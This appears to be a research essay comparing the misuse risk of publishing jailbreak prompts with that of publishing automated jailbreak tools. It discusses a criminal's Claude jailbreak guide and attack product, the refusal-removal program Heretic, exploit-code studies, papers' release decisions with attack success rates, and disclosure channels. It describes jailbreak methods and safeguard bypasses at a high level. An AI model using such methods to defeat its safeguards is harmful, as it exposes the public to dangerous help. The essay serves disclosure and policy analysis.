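On 13 March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim posted a free Claude Opus jailbreaking guide on a cybercrime forum. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, describes the case, though Infosecurity Magazine dates the post to 31 March. The guide explained six techniques in words and listed other models to try when Claude refused. Trim said he wasn't selling anything and wanted to earn the forum's trust.

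On 21 June Trim came back with AI Pentest Checker, a program that scans websites for weaknesses. It combined 14 conventional scanning programs with a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8, which pursued the most serious flaws, and the open-weight model GLM-5, which wrote reports on exploiting them. He advertised a full report on any target in under ten minutes.

The case shows that a motivated person can turn a written method into software in about three months. But Trim wrote the guide himself, so his product isn't evidence that the guide enabled anyone else to build one. Maor mentions one forum user who replied in technical detail and confirmed that the methods worked, but doesn't mention any reader who built a tool or any victim of Trim's. It's also unclear how much business Trim was doing, since he was giving his first 50 testers free access and still looking for partners to make money from it.

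The form did matter to Trim's customers. Readers of the guide needed a Claude account and the patience to try the techniques, while users of the product, AI Pentest Checker, needed only an access key. But AI Pentest Checker is a tool for attacking websites, with the jailbreak as one component, rather than a search program.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite a second case that involves no software, based on reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Neither account traces the techniques to a research paper, but both suggest that written or spoken instruction is enough for some determined people to jailbreak a model.

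### Heretic and the effect of packaging

Heretic is a free program that edits the weights of an open-weight model so that the model stops refusing requests. It doesn't search for prompts, and it can't easily be used on closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT. It is still a useful case because the method was public well before the program, so we can compare the period when only the method was available with the period after the program's release.

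10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) makes this comparison by counting altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals took some programming and some knowledge of how models work internally. Heretic, a tool released that month, reduced this to a single command. In the 22 months before its release, people published about 89 newly altered models a month. In the four and a half months after it, they published about 338 a month, and the number of people or groups who had ever made one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

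Heretic probably didn't cause the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new altered models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people made about 183 models a month with Heretic, and the number made by other methods also rose, from 89 a month to about 155. Some of those 155 may have been made with Heretic, because 10a Labs found no sign of which technique was used for about a fifth of all the models it counted. But some Heretic users would have made altered models with the older methods if Heretic hadn't been available.

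Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the report, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The monthly figures from 10a Labs imply only about 800 Heretic models by early March. Unless output rose sharply in the spring, Weidmann's total probably includes repackaged copies or models that 10a Labs missed.

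Download counts don't measure misuse, and one person can download many models. 10a Labs got somewhat closer to measuring actual use by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications that ran on uncensored models. It found 1,643, and a language model classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. Nobody checked the language model's accuracy against human judgements.

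The timing of these applications weakens the case that Heretic caused their growth. Programmers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, and the growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs links the surge to Ollama, a service that lets people install a ready-made model with one command. Packaging seems to have mattered here too, but it helped application builders by making altered models easier to run, not easier to make.

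Little evidence links Heretic to a particular crime. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, describes a forum user who wanted an AI model's help with scam calls and another who recommended Heretic. It also describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, but doesn't say how that model had lost its safeguards. These models run on people's own computers, so their developers can't see what anyone asks them.

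Research code usually resembles the older, more awkward way of altering models, so releasing it may have a much smaller effect than releasing Heretic did, at least until somebody turns it into a product.

### Exploit code and attacks on software

Software security has better data, because public databases list flaws and security companies record many of the attacks on them. Researchers in that field have argued for decades about whether to publish exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw by attacking it.

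The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study with Kenna Security, covers 13 million devices and other assets at nearly 500 organisations. Flaws with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as flaws without it, and attackers used them against six times as many organisations. When the code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. Early publication didn't lead organisations to patch sooner, and security companies were slower to produce the signatures that detect an attack.

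Most published exploits nevertheless had no recorded victims. According to *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, a Help Net Security news report on the same study, 6.5 percent of flaws had public code, and 1.3 percent, or one in five of those with code, also had known attacks. About two-thirds of the exploitation the researchers observed involved no known public code, although many attacks don't need any.

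The 15-fold difference may overstate how much publication increased attacks, because a serious flaw in a popular product attracts both researchers, who write exploits for it, and criminals, who would have attacked it anyway. Sometimes the attacks come first and prompt a researcher to write the exploit. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, a 2017 study of a Russian criminal market, shows that attackers favored serious flaws, using 93 percent of the critical flaws traded there compared with 62 percent of the others.

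*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) cites earlier research in which the existence of an exploit predicted attacks much better than the flaw's official severity score did. The exploit may have helped the attackers, or its author may have noticed the same opportunity they did. Adjusting for severity scores can't fully separate these two explanations.

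In some cases the sequence of events leaves less doubt. FireEye, a security company, listed nine flaws that attackers exploited within two days of exploit code appearing in 2018 and 2019. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* reports that attackers used an exploit for a flaw called React2Shell against more than 50 organisations within hours of the exploit's publication in December 2025. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, 2026) cites an interval of 22 minutes. However, people collect these cases because they are fast, so they may not be typical.

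The security company Mandiant looked at a wider set of 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and used by attackers. It found no consistent correlation between the date an exploit came out and the date attacks began, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers had used 97 of these flaws before a patch existed, so code released after the patch couldn't have prompted the first attack. The sample also leaves out every flaw that nobody attacked, so it can't be used to determine whether publishing code makes an attack more likely.

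Even the recorded dates of attacks are unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to determine when attackers first used each of 3,758 flaws, but found that one of their data sources recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack. This error accounted for 40 percent of the attack dates in their first measurement. Anyone using such data to test whether attacks follow publication would find that attacks begin on the day of publication, because both dates would refer to the same event.

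Together, the studies make it likely that public exploit code speeds up some attacks and spreads them to more victims, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is.

### What software flaws can't tell us about jailbreaks

Exploit code is runnable, but it attacks one known flaw and stops working once the target is patched. In that respect it is more like a published jailbreak prompt than a program that searches for new ones. The studies of exploit code may therefore be better evidence about the danger of publishing static outputs than about the danger of publishing tools.

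The software equivalent of a jailbreak search program would be one that finds new software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can do this, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology companies, which couldn't get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers exploited didn't change, and the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds from 1.4 percent.

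This is encouraging evidence for gated release, but it doesn't show what would have happened if criminals had received the model on the same day. As a side effect of the restricted access, independent researchers who had worked only on these firms' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch and moved on to other companies' code.

A published prompt could stop working much sooner than a published exploit, because an AI company can change a hosted model for everyone at once. A software patch normally removes the flaw, but each user has to install it. In the Kenna and Cyentia study, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products, and more than 900 days for Linux and SAP.

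A company that blocks one jailbreak prompt may leave the underlying weakness in place. JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities* observes that most security researchers now accept publication after the affected companies have had reasonable time to respond. That practice works best when the response fixes the problem. If nobody knows how to fix a class of jailbreaks, a waiting period may only postpone the misuse.

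### When an open-weight model will do

A jailbreak of a closed model gives a misuser little extra if an open-weight model without safeguards offers the same help. Open-weight models have narrowed the gap, and an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that is right, jailbreaking the best closed model gives a misuser a head start of months over someone who waits for an open-weight model to catch up.

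Those months matter most for tasks AI models have only just learned to do. Mosk cites an American government test of how well models write working exploits for software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. A jailbreak of Mythos Preview would therefore have given a criminal help that other leading closed models couldn't match. Somebody who wants a script for scam calls doesn't need the newest model.

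Trim's choices fit this pattern. His guide mentioned that readers could rent a server for $3 an hour and run an uncensored GLM-5, so he knew about the open-weight alternative. He still used Claude for the most demanding part of his product and GLM-5 for writing the reports. He may have found Claude better at the work, but price could also explain the choice, since he had bought access to Claude from a grey-market reseller for $4. The Claude name may also have helped him attract customers.

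Open-weight models without safeguards are imperfect substitutes in other ways. 10a Labs cites research in which such models complied with only 74.1 percent of unsafe requests, and a model that complies can still be wrong. Removing a model's refusals also can't give it knowledge it never had. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its gpt-oss models, and WXXI News reports early research in which filtering out material on biological weapons reduced harmful answers. If more developers filter their training data, jailbreaks of closed models will stay useful for longer on the filtered subjects.

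### The comparison nobody has made

No public source compares misuse traced to a released academic attack tool with misuse traced to released prompts, and none of the cases above began with either. PAIR and similar programs have been public for years without a documented crime involving them. That might mean that criminals don't bother with them, but it might equally mean that nobody has looked for such crimes.

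Software security again offers a model for such a study. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020) investigated which hackers were using attack tools that security researchers had published as open source. He compiled dozens of published code libraries, extracted their characteristic patterns and searched for them in a large database of malware. His map covered 129 tools, and Information Security Buzz (2020) reports that their users ranged from low-level gangs to state-sponsored groups. This suggests that criminals do use published attack tools, at least in software security.

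Litvak could trace the tools because malware built with a library contains that library's code. A jailbreak search program leaves only a prompt, which contains none of the program's code. A prompt copied from a published list is much easier to recognise, because an AI company can match its text.

A simple count would therefore make prompts look more dangerous than tools, even if both caused the same amount of misuse. Suppose published prompts and a published tool each led to 100 cases, and investigators could identify the source in 80 of the prompt cases but only 10 of the tool cases. The record would then contain eight times as many cases attributed to prompts.

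AI companies could reduce it by searching their logs for the long runs of revised requests that search programs produce. The public currently gets no regular figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have proposed an independent clearinghouse that would publish how often people report jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long companies take to fix them. The clearinghouse would also need to record where each jailbreak came from.

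Even if we knew the source, we still wouldn't know what the misuser would have done without it. Litvak's map has the same limitation, since some of the hackers on it could have written their own tools. A company could better judge the effect of a tool's release by counting jailbreak attempts before and after it, both on models the tool can break and on models it can't. If attempts rose only on the vulnerable models, the release would be a likely cause.

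## What do research teams release, and what reasons do they give?

Nobody has measured whether published prompts or published tools lead to more misuse, so research teams have to use their own judgement about what to release. Most explain their decision in a few sentences near the end of the paper, in an ethics statement or a note on broader impact. Recent statements contradict each other, sometimes about very similar work.

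The clearest contrast in what teams release is between two that each trained a language model to write jailbreaks. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), in which a judge scores the target's replies and further training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones. IHO's developers offer the trained attacker to everyone but withhold its prompts. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other so that the defender would learn to refuse a wide range of attacks. They publish an edited archive of the attacker's prompts but withhold the attacker itself.

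Two other teams studied existing jailbreaks. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a model is to answer a harmful request when its most probable reply is a refusal. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attack that adds a computed disturbance to a recording of a spoken request.

The table compares these four papers with the MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues. The papers are only a selection from the field, so the table can't show which choice is most common.

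| Paper | Released to everyone | Withheld or restricted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* | Code and trained attacker models | A dataset of attack prompts or model replies | Using a prompt takes no skill or computing power, while the method is simple and others should be able to repeat the tests |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Measurement code, categories of harmful behaviour, overall results | Full prompts, template text, records of attacks | To limit dual-use risk |
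| Chen and colleagues | Code, settings, model replies, judge scores | Finished attack recordings | Others can recreate the results without receiving the recordings |
| Yu and colleagues | Defender weights, training code, evaluation tools, a sanitised archive of attacks | Attacker weights; the full archive requires a non-misuse agreement | Training produces better and more varied attack prompts, which people could misuse |
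| Maple and colleagues | Test results and a general account of the failures | Prompts, templates, code, detailed settings | To keep readers from rebuilding the attacks |

### Releasing code without the finished attacks

IHO's developers want their attack to become a standard test like AutoAttack, which researchers use to compare defences for image classifiers under the same conditions. Everyone who builds a defence would need access to the code to run such a test. The developers also argue that public awareness of weak safeguards currently does more good than secrecy, and that IHO adds only marginal risk beyond that of existing jailbreaks.

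The claim of marginal risk can be true even though IHO did much better than competing attacks in a research test. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal processing behind a model's harmful answers, IHO succeeded on 62 percent of the requests used in its training, and no competing attack exceeded 32 percent. But the defended model was a small version of Llama 3, and misusers who want a model of that size can download one without safeguards, so the attack may give them little that they lacked.

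A more worrying test by the same team suggests that someone who downloads a trained attacker may be able to use it on a commercial model without training anything. The team tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model that its provider serves with an undisclosed filter. An IHO attacker trained only on an open-weight Qwen model succeeded on 92.5 percent of requests, with up to 128 attempts each, while an attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 85 percent. An automated judge produced these figures. Checking a sample by hand lowered the estimates, but the team still considers them high.

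Using the released attacker takes more skill than pasting a prompt, but much less than building IHO. The attacker can also write prompts for new requests, while the withheld prompts would cover only the 100 harmful requests that the team tested. The attacker did about as well on the 40 of those requests that the team had kept out of its training as on the other 60.

The team's experience gives some support for releasing the tool anyway. OpenAI suspended the researchers' account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming, and they avoided Anthropic's models for similar reasons. An anonymous misuser running the same program could expect to be suspended too. But the Qwen-trained attacker's success on GLM suggests that a misuser could partly avoid this by training on a downloaded model and sending the commercial one far fewer queries.

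Kapoor and colleagues also withhold the finished attacks, but much of that material is probably available elsewhere. Their 18 templates include well-known jailbreaks such as DAN. Their code is new, and although they wrote it to measure a model's weaknesses, it can also improve an attack. When they used it to choose a template for each request, the success rate was 2.6 to 7.4 times as high as when they chose at random. They also used it to guide TAP, the tree-search attack. On a small Llama model, ordinary TAP succeeded in 57 percent of runs, while at least one of ordinary and guided TAP succeeded in 78 percent.

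The release is defensible. The code needs the model's internal probabilities for each word, so it is mainly useful against models that people can download. Someone who wants to misuse such a model can remove its refusals directly with a program like Heretic, and has little need for a better way to search for jailbreaks. This limited range of targets is a stronger reason to publish the code than the general aim of limiting dual-use risk is to withhold it, since that aim could justify withholding almost anything.

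Withholding the templates makes the results harder for other researchers to reproduce. Kapoor and colleagues used only open-weight models so that others could repeat the work without paying for a commercial service. But small changes in wording can alter an attack's success rate, so a reader who has to find or write replacement templates may get different results.

Chen and colleagues withhold recordings that a reader with their code could recreate, so withholding them mainly stops people who wouldn't run the code. They plan to publish the settings and random seeds (the starting numbers that make a program's random choices repeatable), and all their experiments together took less than 100 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. If renting one costs $2 an hour, repeating the project would cost less than $200.

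The recordings would be of little use to most misusers anyway. Disturbances made for one of the study's two audio models did not work on the other, and both models are public. Withholding the recordings therefore seems to be a precaution that prevents little harm but also causes other researchers little inconvenience.

Chen and colleagues plan to publish the model's replies, which IHO's developers withhold, because others may need them to reproduce the scores. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies, and if OpenAI changes that model, nobody will be able to reproduce the scores without the original replies. On a sample of 50 requests, GPT-4o-mini judged 76 percent of the attacks successful, while a newer model judged 64 percent successful.

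Published replies also carry a risk, but these probably add little to what people can already obtain, because they come from a fairly small public model answering a standard list of requests. Publishing a leading model's answers about biological weapons would be much harder to defend.

### Keeping the attacker private

Yu and colleagues had good reason to withhold their attacker, even though it was a by-product, because it also worked on models it hadn't trained against. They tested it on four such models with 600 harmful requests. It succeeded on an average of 67.7 percent of them, compared with 33.5 percent before training. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training raised its success rate from 24.7 to 65 percent. These models are no longer among the strongest, but the test shows that the weights would be useful to someone who only knew how to run them.

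The archive stores attacks that succeeded during training. The team sorts them into 120 categories, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. By the end of training, every category contained at least one attack. The public version keeps the structure of each attack but leaves out operational details.

How much this editing protects depends on which part of a prompt makes the attack succeed. FAR.AI's red-teamers found that well-known techniques still worked once they had written new prompts for them, so a patient reader might learn a good deal from a prompt's structure alone. Defenders can use the edited archive to see which kinds of attack they have overlooked, but they would need the complete prompts in the full archive to test whether a patch works.

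People who want access to the full archive must agree not to misuse it. This agreement can deter researchers with jobs and reputations to lose, but it does much less to deter someone applying under a false name, so its value depends on whether anyone checks applicants' identities.

The training code may weaken the protection further. Yu and colleagues list "training code" among the public items in one place and "defender training code" in another, which matters because the attacker and defender are trained in the same process. The paper also includes pseudocode for that process and the instructions used to generate the attacker's first training examples, so a skilled reader with a server with eight A100 chips could probably train a similar attacker whichever version of the code is public.

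Withholding an attack model's weights would delay readers who can train their own from the published method, and it would stop people who can run a model but can't train one. The people who can't train one are probably a much larger group. The growth in altered open-weight models after Heretic's release suggests that keeping a trained attack model private may be worthwhile even if the training method is public.

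### The same two risks in opposite order

IHO's developers treat the prompts as a greater risk than the attacker, and Yu and colleagues do the reverse. Yu and colleagues also restrict their unedited prompts, but they will share them with people who accept their terms, while they don't offer the attacker to anyone outside the team.

The earlier measure of misuse in person-days makes the disagreement more precise. Let N be the number of people who would misuse a release and T the number of days it keeps working. Published prompts cause more misuse than a published tool when

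N(prompts) / N(tool) > T(tool) / T(prompts).

If 20 times as many people would misuse the prompts as would misuse the tool, the tool is the greater risk only if it keeps working more than 20 times as long as the prompts do. (This ignores tool users who share the prompts they find.) When IHO's developers say that prompts require no skill, they are making a claim about how many more people would misuse them. Yu and colleagues' concern about varied attacks bears mainly on how much longer the tool keeps working, because a model developer who blocks one style of attack still has to deal with the others. Neither release statement gives a figure for either ratio.

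The teams seem to worry about different misusers. IHO's developers are worried about someone who would paste a prompt but wouldn't install a program. Withholding Yu and colleagues' attacker doesn't stop that person from copying a prompt, but it hinders someone who wants a steady supply of new ones. Both kinds of people were involved with AI Pentest Checker. Trim, the criminal who built it, had the patience to work with a model himself, while his customers wanted a finished product.

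Neither statement covers how quickly developers block published prompts, although the ranking depends on it. If a company blocks a prompt within a day, the right side of the inequality becomes large and the tool is probably worse. On a downloaded model, nobody can block the prompts or the tool, so the right side is about 1 and the prompts cause more misuse whenever more people would use them. Most of the models that the two teams attacked can be downloaded, which favours the IHO developers' ranking for those models, although misusers who can remove the refusals themselves gain little from either release.

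How hard a tool is to rebuild also affects the decision to release it. IHO's developers call their method "structurally straightforward", and Jailbreak Foundry's success with simple attacks suggests that withholding such code achieves little. But a reader who rebuilt the program would still have to train the attacker model, and the team is releasing trained ones. Simplicity is therefore a better reason to release the code than to release the models.

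When an attack is simple, releasing its code also helps defenders less, since they could write it themselves. From an official version, they mostly gain the assurance that everyone is running the same attack, which is a substantial benefit for a team trying to establish a standard test.

Yu and colleagues' attacker would be harder to reproduce. They used a commercial model to write training examples, then trained the attacker on them before starting its contest with the defender. Without this initial training, the average success rate on outside models was 52.7 percent instead of 67.7 percent. Having the weights therefore saves a misuser more work than a simple description of the method might suggest.

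### Releasing what the paper is about

A less flattering explanation is that each team may have released only what readers needed to check its main claim. IHO's developers claim to have a strong attack and release the attacker, while Yu and colleagues claim to have a strong defender and release that. Kapoor and colleagues propose a measurement and publish the code that performs it. Chen and colleagues analyse changes in a success rate and publish the underlying scores.

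This explanation fits all four papers at least as well as the teams' stated views on risk. It is also sensible for a team to give more weight to releasing an item that other researchers need. But this means that a release decision is weak evidence of which item the researchers consider more dangerous. A by-product is easier to withhold than a main contribution that is also the most dangerous item. The UK AI Security Institute faced that harder decision with Boundary Point Jailbreaking and released neither the successful strings nor the code.

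Conference rules leave teams free to choose what to release. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist, and Yu and colleagues include theirs in their paper. The NeurIPS guidelines don't require authors to publish code, but they require some reasonable way for others to reproduce or verify the work. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because its code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

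Teams that release models or data with a high risk of misuse should also provide safeguards, such as usage rules or limits on access. According to the checklist, effective safeguards are difficult to provide, and a good-faith effort is enough. A team could satisfy these rules by withholding either the attack tool or the prompts, as long as it explained its choice and gave others a way to check the result.

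### The JailbreakBench precedent

JailbreakBench, a benchmark from 2024, is often the reference point in this debate. Its creators include all six researchers who built PAIR. Along with a list of 100 harmful behaviours, it provides a public collection of prompts that have jailbroken models, so that researchers can test different defences against the same attacks.

Kapoor and colleagues cite the benchmark's release norms to explain why they withhold full prompts and recommend sharing attack records only under restrictions. They don't say which norm they mean. A public store of successful prompts more naturally supports publishing prompts than withholding them.

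IHO's developers used the same 100 behaviours and also withheld their prompts, but they justified this with their own argument about skill and computing power rather than the benchmark's example. So the public store hasn't created a settled rule, even among researchers who use the benchmark. A team can withhold its prompts, which departs from the benchmark's practice, and still describe that as following the benchmark's norms.

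JailbreakBench's decision to publish its prompts is also a weaker precedent than it was in 2024. A prompt that breaks a leading model today can give access to much more capable help, especially with hacking, than the fairly weak assistance available from a jailbroken small model then. A team can agree that JailbreakBench was right to publish and still withhold new prompts that work on a stronger model.

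### Nearly everything, or very little

*SoK* released much more than the papers in the table, publishing both its large collection of jailbreak prompts and its test records, including the models' outputs. The prompts came from existing sources, so including any one of them probably did little to help misusers. But gathering them in one place saves work, and collecting and adapting public techniques was the hard part of building FAR.AI's toolkit.

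The same convenience is the main attraction for defenders, since a small company can train or test a filter on the collection without searching dozens of websites. The case for releasing everything is strongest when the material is old and scattered, because a determined misuser can already find some of it, while a tidy collection most helps people who need broad coverage.

MLCommons keeps its benchmark's test set private. It would have reason to do this even if every prompt were harmless, because developers can't train on test prompts they haven't seen. An academic team publishing a new attack usually can't use this argument, because it isn't asking anyone to take the same test year after year.

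When a team keeps its materials secret, others also have to trust its results. An industry consortium can run its own tests and ask others to accept the scores, but a university group that claimed a high success rate and released nothing would have trouble persuading anyone.

IHO's developers propose keeping a test useful by publicly releasing a program that writes new prompts for each target, rather than by hiding a fixed set of prompts. But a model developer could train a model to resist IHO's attacks, and a high score would then be little evidence that the model resists other attacks. A public attack program might therefore need regular replacement too.

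### Unclear release statements

Some announcements don't specify what is being released. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UNIATTACK, a system that combines the effective parts of existing attacks into new templates. In the abstract, the researchers announce that the UNIATTACK "artifact" is available. Computer scientists use this term for the files that accompany a paper, so it could mean the templates, the program that makes them, or both.

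Whether a team releases attack outputs or the program that generates them would normally determine how long the release helps a misuser. But UNIATTACK's templates are reusable, and the system needed an average of 1.01 to 2.81 queries to succeed. A misuser with a template that works this quickly does not need the program until a developer blocks the template, so publishing the templates and withholding the program would protect very little at first.

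Even a detailed statement may describe a plan instead of a completed release. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* describes its code and models as already available in the abstract, but its reproducibility statement says they will be released once a conference or journal accepts the paper. Chen and colleagues likewise describe what their repository will contain. Anyone studying the effects of these decisions would have to check what the teams uploaded and when.

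Research teams are often less specific about their reasons than about which files they release. Yu and colleagues explain why their attack prompts could be dangerous, but not why the attacker's weights need stricter protection than the prompts. Kapoor and colleagues cite dual-use risk for withholding the templates, but don't explain why their code is safer. Chen and colleagues explain how others can manage without the recordings, but not what harm the recordings would do. Of these four teams, only IHO's developers say why they consider the item they withhold more dangerous than the one they release.

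## How do disclosure procedures and severity ratings treat prompts and tools?

A research team that finds a jailbreak can tell the model's developer in private and wait an agreed time for a fix before publishing, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. This makes a published prompt much safer, because the prompt may no longer work by the time anyone reads it. It reduces the risk from a runnable tool less, because the tool can search for another prompt once the developer has blocked the first. Developers have also begun drafting scales for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which a team could in principle use to compare forms of release before choosing one.

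### From private report to publication

Software security has relied on coordinated disclosure for decades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold up CERT/CC as the model. Since 1988, this coordination centre has taken in reports of software flaws, arranged fixes with the affected companies and supported publication once the fixes are out. Applied to a jailbreak, the procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the developer the prompt, the replies it obtained and the version of the model.
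2. The developer runs the prompt to confirm that it works and judges how serious it is.
3. The developer blocks the jailbreak, while the researcher stays silent for an agreed period, called an embargo.
4. The researcher publishes once the fix is in place or the embargo has run out.

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) advised developers on how to invite reports of safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended defining clearly what counts as a finding and dealing with weaknesses found in an internal review before asking outsiders for more. They also wanted reports to be easy to track and reproduce.

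Reproducing a jailbreak is harder than reproducing most software flaws, because a model's replies vary. Prompts worked about one time in five when Hughes and colleagues re-sent them. A developer who tries such a prompt ten times has an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of seeing only failures, and might wrongly close the report. A useful report states how many times the researcher sent the prompt and how often it worked. The two agencies also warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that a disclosure programme doesn't by itself make a model more secure.

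A private report can include both the prompt and the attack program with little risk unless it leaks. The prompt is enough for the second step, but the program helps with the third because the developer can run it against the new block to see whether a variation gets through. AISI, for instance, helped two companies reproduce Boundary Point Jailbreaking before publishing it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that embargoes in software security traditionally lasted a few months. That may be longer than necessary for a single prompt, since Sangfor can retrain its filter within a day, but it may be far too short for a search method that keeps finding new prompts.

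### One jailbreak, several developers

When a prompt works on models from several companies, the researcher has to warn all of them and can't safely publish until the slowest has finished its fix. Suppose each of five companies has an 80 percent chance of finishing before the embargo ends, independently of the others. The chance that all five finish in time is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If an open-weight model is also vulnerable, the embargo can't protect copies that people have already downloaded.

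Contracts can prevent the researcher from giving these warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, replies and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these terms don't clearly allow a participant to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. The agreements are meant to keep prompts from people who would misuse them, but they could also stop another developer from learning about a prompt it needs to block.

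Companies can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and reported on its progress in February 2026, according to its *Publications* page. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much its members use this channel.

### When there is no complete fix

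A software company can usually remove a flaw by correcting the faulty code, but CNAS argues that developers can't remove jailbreaks from a model so completely. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no set of examples teaches it to do this perfectly. Developers can make the remaining errors very hard to find, but some will always exist.

Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right answer to jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiment supports that reply for known kinds of attack, but not for attackers who adapt to the new block. A developer that refuses reports because a complete fix is difficult gives up partial fixes, which are often quick.

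An embargo on a prompt can end once the developer has successfully blocked it, but an embargo on a search method has no clear end point because the method may never stop finding new jailbreaks. A team can instead tie publication to a defence that makes the method harder to use, as AISI did with batch-level monitoring.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose more secrecy than publishing only prompts or only tools would allow. An NDA would cover full prompts and harmful replies, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once a fix was in place or a reasonable period had passed. They don't mention attack code, though a working program would hardly count as a high-level description. The caution makes sense for a prompt that affects several companies, since one company's fix doesn't protect the others.

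### Uneven channels

A researcher's options after finding a jailbreak depend heavily on which developer's model it breaks. The table shows the options available in August 2026, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them.

| Developer and subject | Where to report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Public programme | Open to anyone, no NDA and no payment; the researcher agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
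| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme | The company must accept the researcher, who signs an NDA |
| OpenAI, CBRN | Bounty programme | The company must accept the researcher, who signs an NDA |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No guarantee of any action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | The bounty programme excludes problems with the model |
| Meta | No specific route | Disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks |

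Anthropic's most open channel for reporting jailbreaks is for those that enable cyberattacks, although CBRN jailbreaks could do at least as much harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure after the US government intervened over Fable 5's cyber capabilities. They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages some companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence.

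Researchers without a good channel for reporting their findings may post them publicly, and some might sell them. Others avoid formal programmes because of the terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

In August 2025, Barton-Cooper was building a program that wrote realistic transcripts of misbehaving AI agents, to train systems that detect such behaviour, and planned to release the code. In September, a few hours' work turned one of its prompts into a universal jailbreak template that worked on several companies' models. In October, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

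Barton-Cooper eventually published test results for 23 models and a general account of the techniques, but withheld the template and offered a fuller version to affected developers and government institutes. All the techniques were already public, so the template was the main danger. Publishing results for each model still carried some risk, since it showed misusers which models were easiest to break. By then, some developers had fixed the problem, while others had released new models without fixing it. As in this case, research code can contain a dangerous static prompt even when it wasn't designed as an attack tool.

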